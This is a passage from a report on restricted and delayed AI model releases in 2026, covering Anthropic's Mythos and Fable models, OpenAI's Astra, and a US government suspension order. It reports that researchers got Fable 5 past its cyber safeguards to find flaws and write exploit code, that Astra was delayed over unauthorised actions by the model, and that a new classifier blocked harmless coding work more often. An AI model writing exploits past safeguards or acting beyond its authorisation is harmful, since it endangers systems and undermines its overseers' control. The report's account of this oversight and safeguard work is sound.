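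### Restricted releases in 2026

Most of the restrictions on major models in 2026 were about cyberattacks, not biology.

| Release | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Only selected partners got access | Cyberattacks |
| GPT-Rosalind, April | Only vetted organisations got access | Biology |
| Claude Fable 5, June | An older model answered most biology and chemistry questions | Biology, with other filters for cyberattacks and copying |
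| Claude Mythos 5, June | Cybersecurity partners got access first, selected biologists later | Both |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic suspended access for everyone | A US government order after a bypass of the cyber safeguards |
| GPT-5.6, summer | A small group of partners got access first | A US government request |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September | OpenAI delayed parts of development and release | Cyberattacks and unauthorised actions by the model |

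Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0. Once given a task, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic gave it only to partners who would use it for defence, and said this decision did not stem from the requirements of its scaling policy. The public got similar abilities about two months later, when Fable 5 came out with new safeguards. Anthropic had just withdrawn its implied promise to pause, yet it voluntarily held back its best model. This supports Williams and Freund's view that much would depend on how Anthropic used the new policy.

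OpenAI's statement about Astra is the clearest acknowledgement by either company that a dangerous capability had delayed a designated model. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that over several weeks it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions. It had not announced a launch date, so the length of the release delay is unknown. Astra came out on 3 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days.

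A Critical designation is more likely to delay a model than a High one because it affects work inside the company. A developer can finish filters for customers while training continues, but rules about training and internal use can stop the work that produces the next version. OpenAI's framework required safeguards even for its own staff's use of Astra. According to the system card, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored all work in which the model used tools. Before staff could use it, the model also had to pass alignment tests, which check whether it stays within its instructions. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet these rules.

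The cyber safeguards were also newer than the biological filters, which Anthropic had been running on its best models for a year by mid-2026. For Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This fits the idea that safeguards are most likely to delay a launch when a company has to build a new kind, as both companies did for biology in 2025.

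Biology shaped Fable 5, although Anthropic chose broad filters to avoid waiting for better ones. Anthropic cited the model's greater skill at biological research and its own concern about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous work. In one test of that skill, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without being trained specifically for the task. The data were unpublished, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. But shell assembly is the easiest trait of such a virus to predict, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model could design a dangerous one.

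The US government caused the most complete interruption. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, it ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

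The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but it also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless coding work more often.
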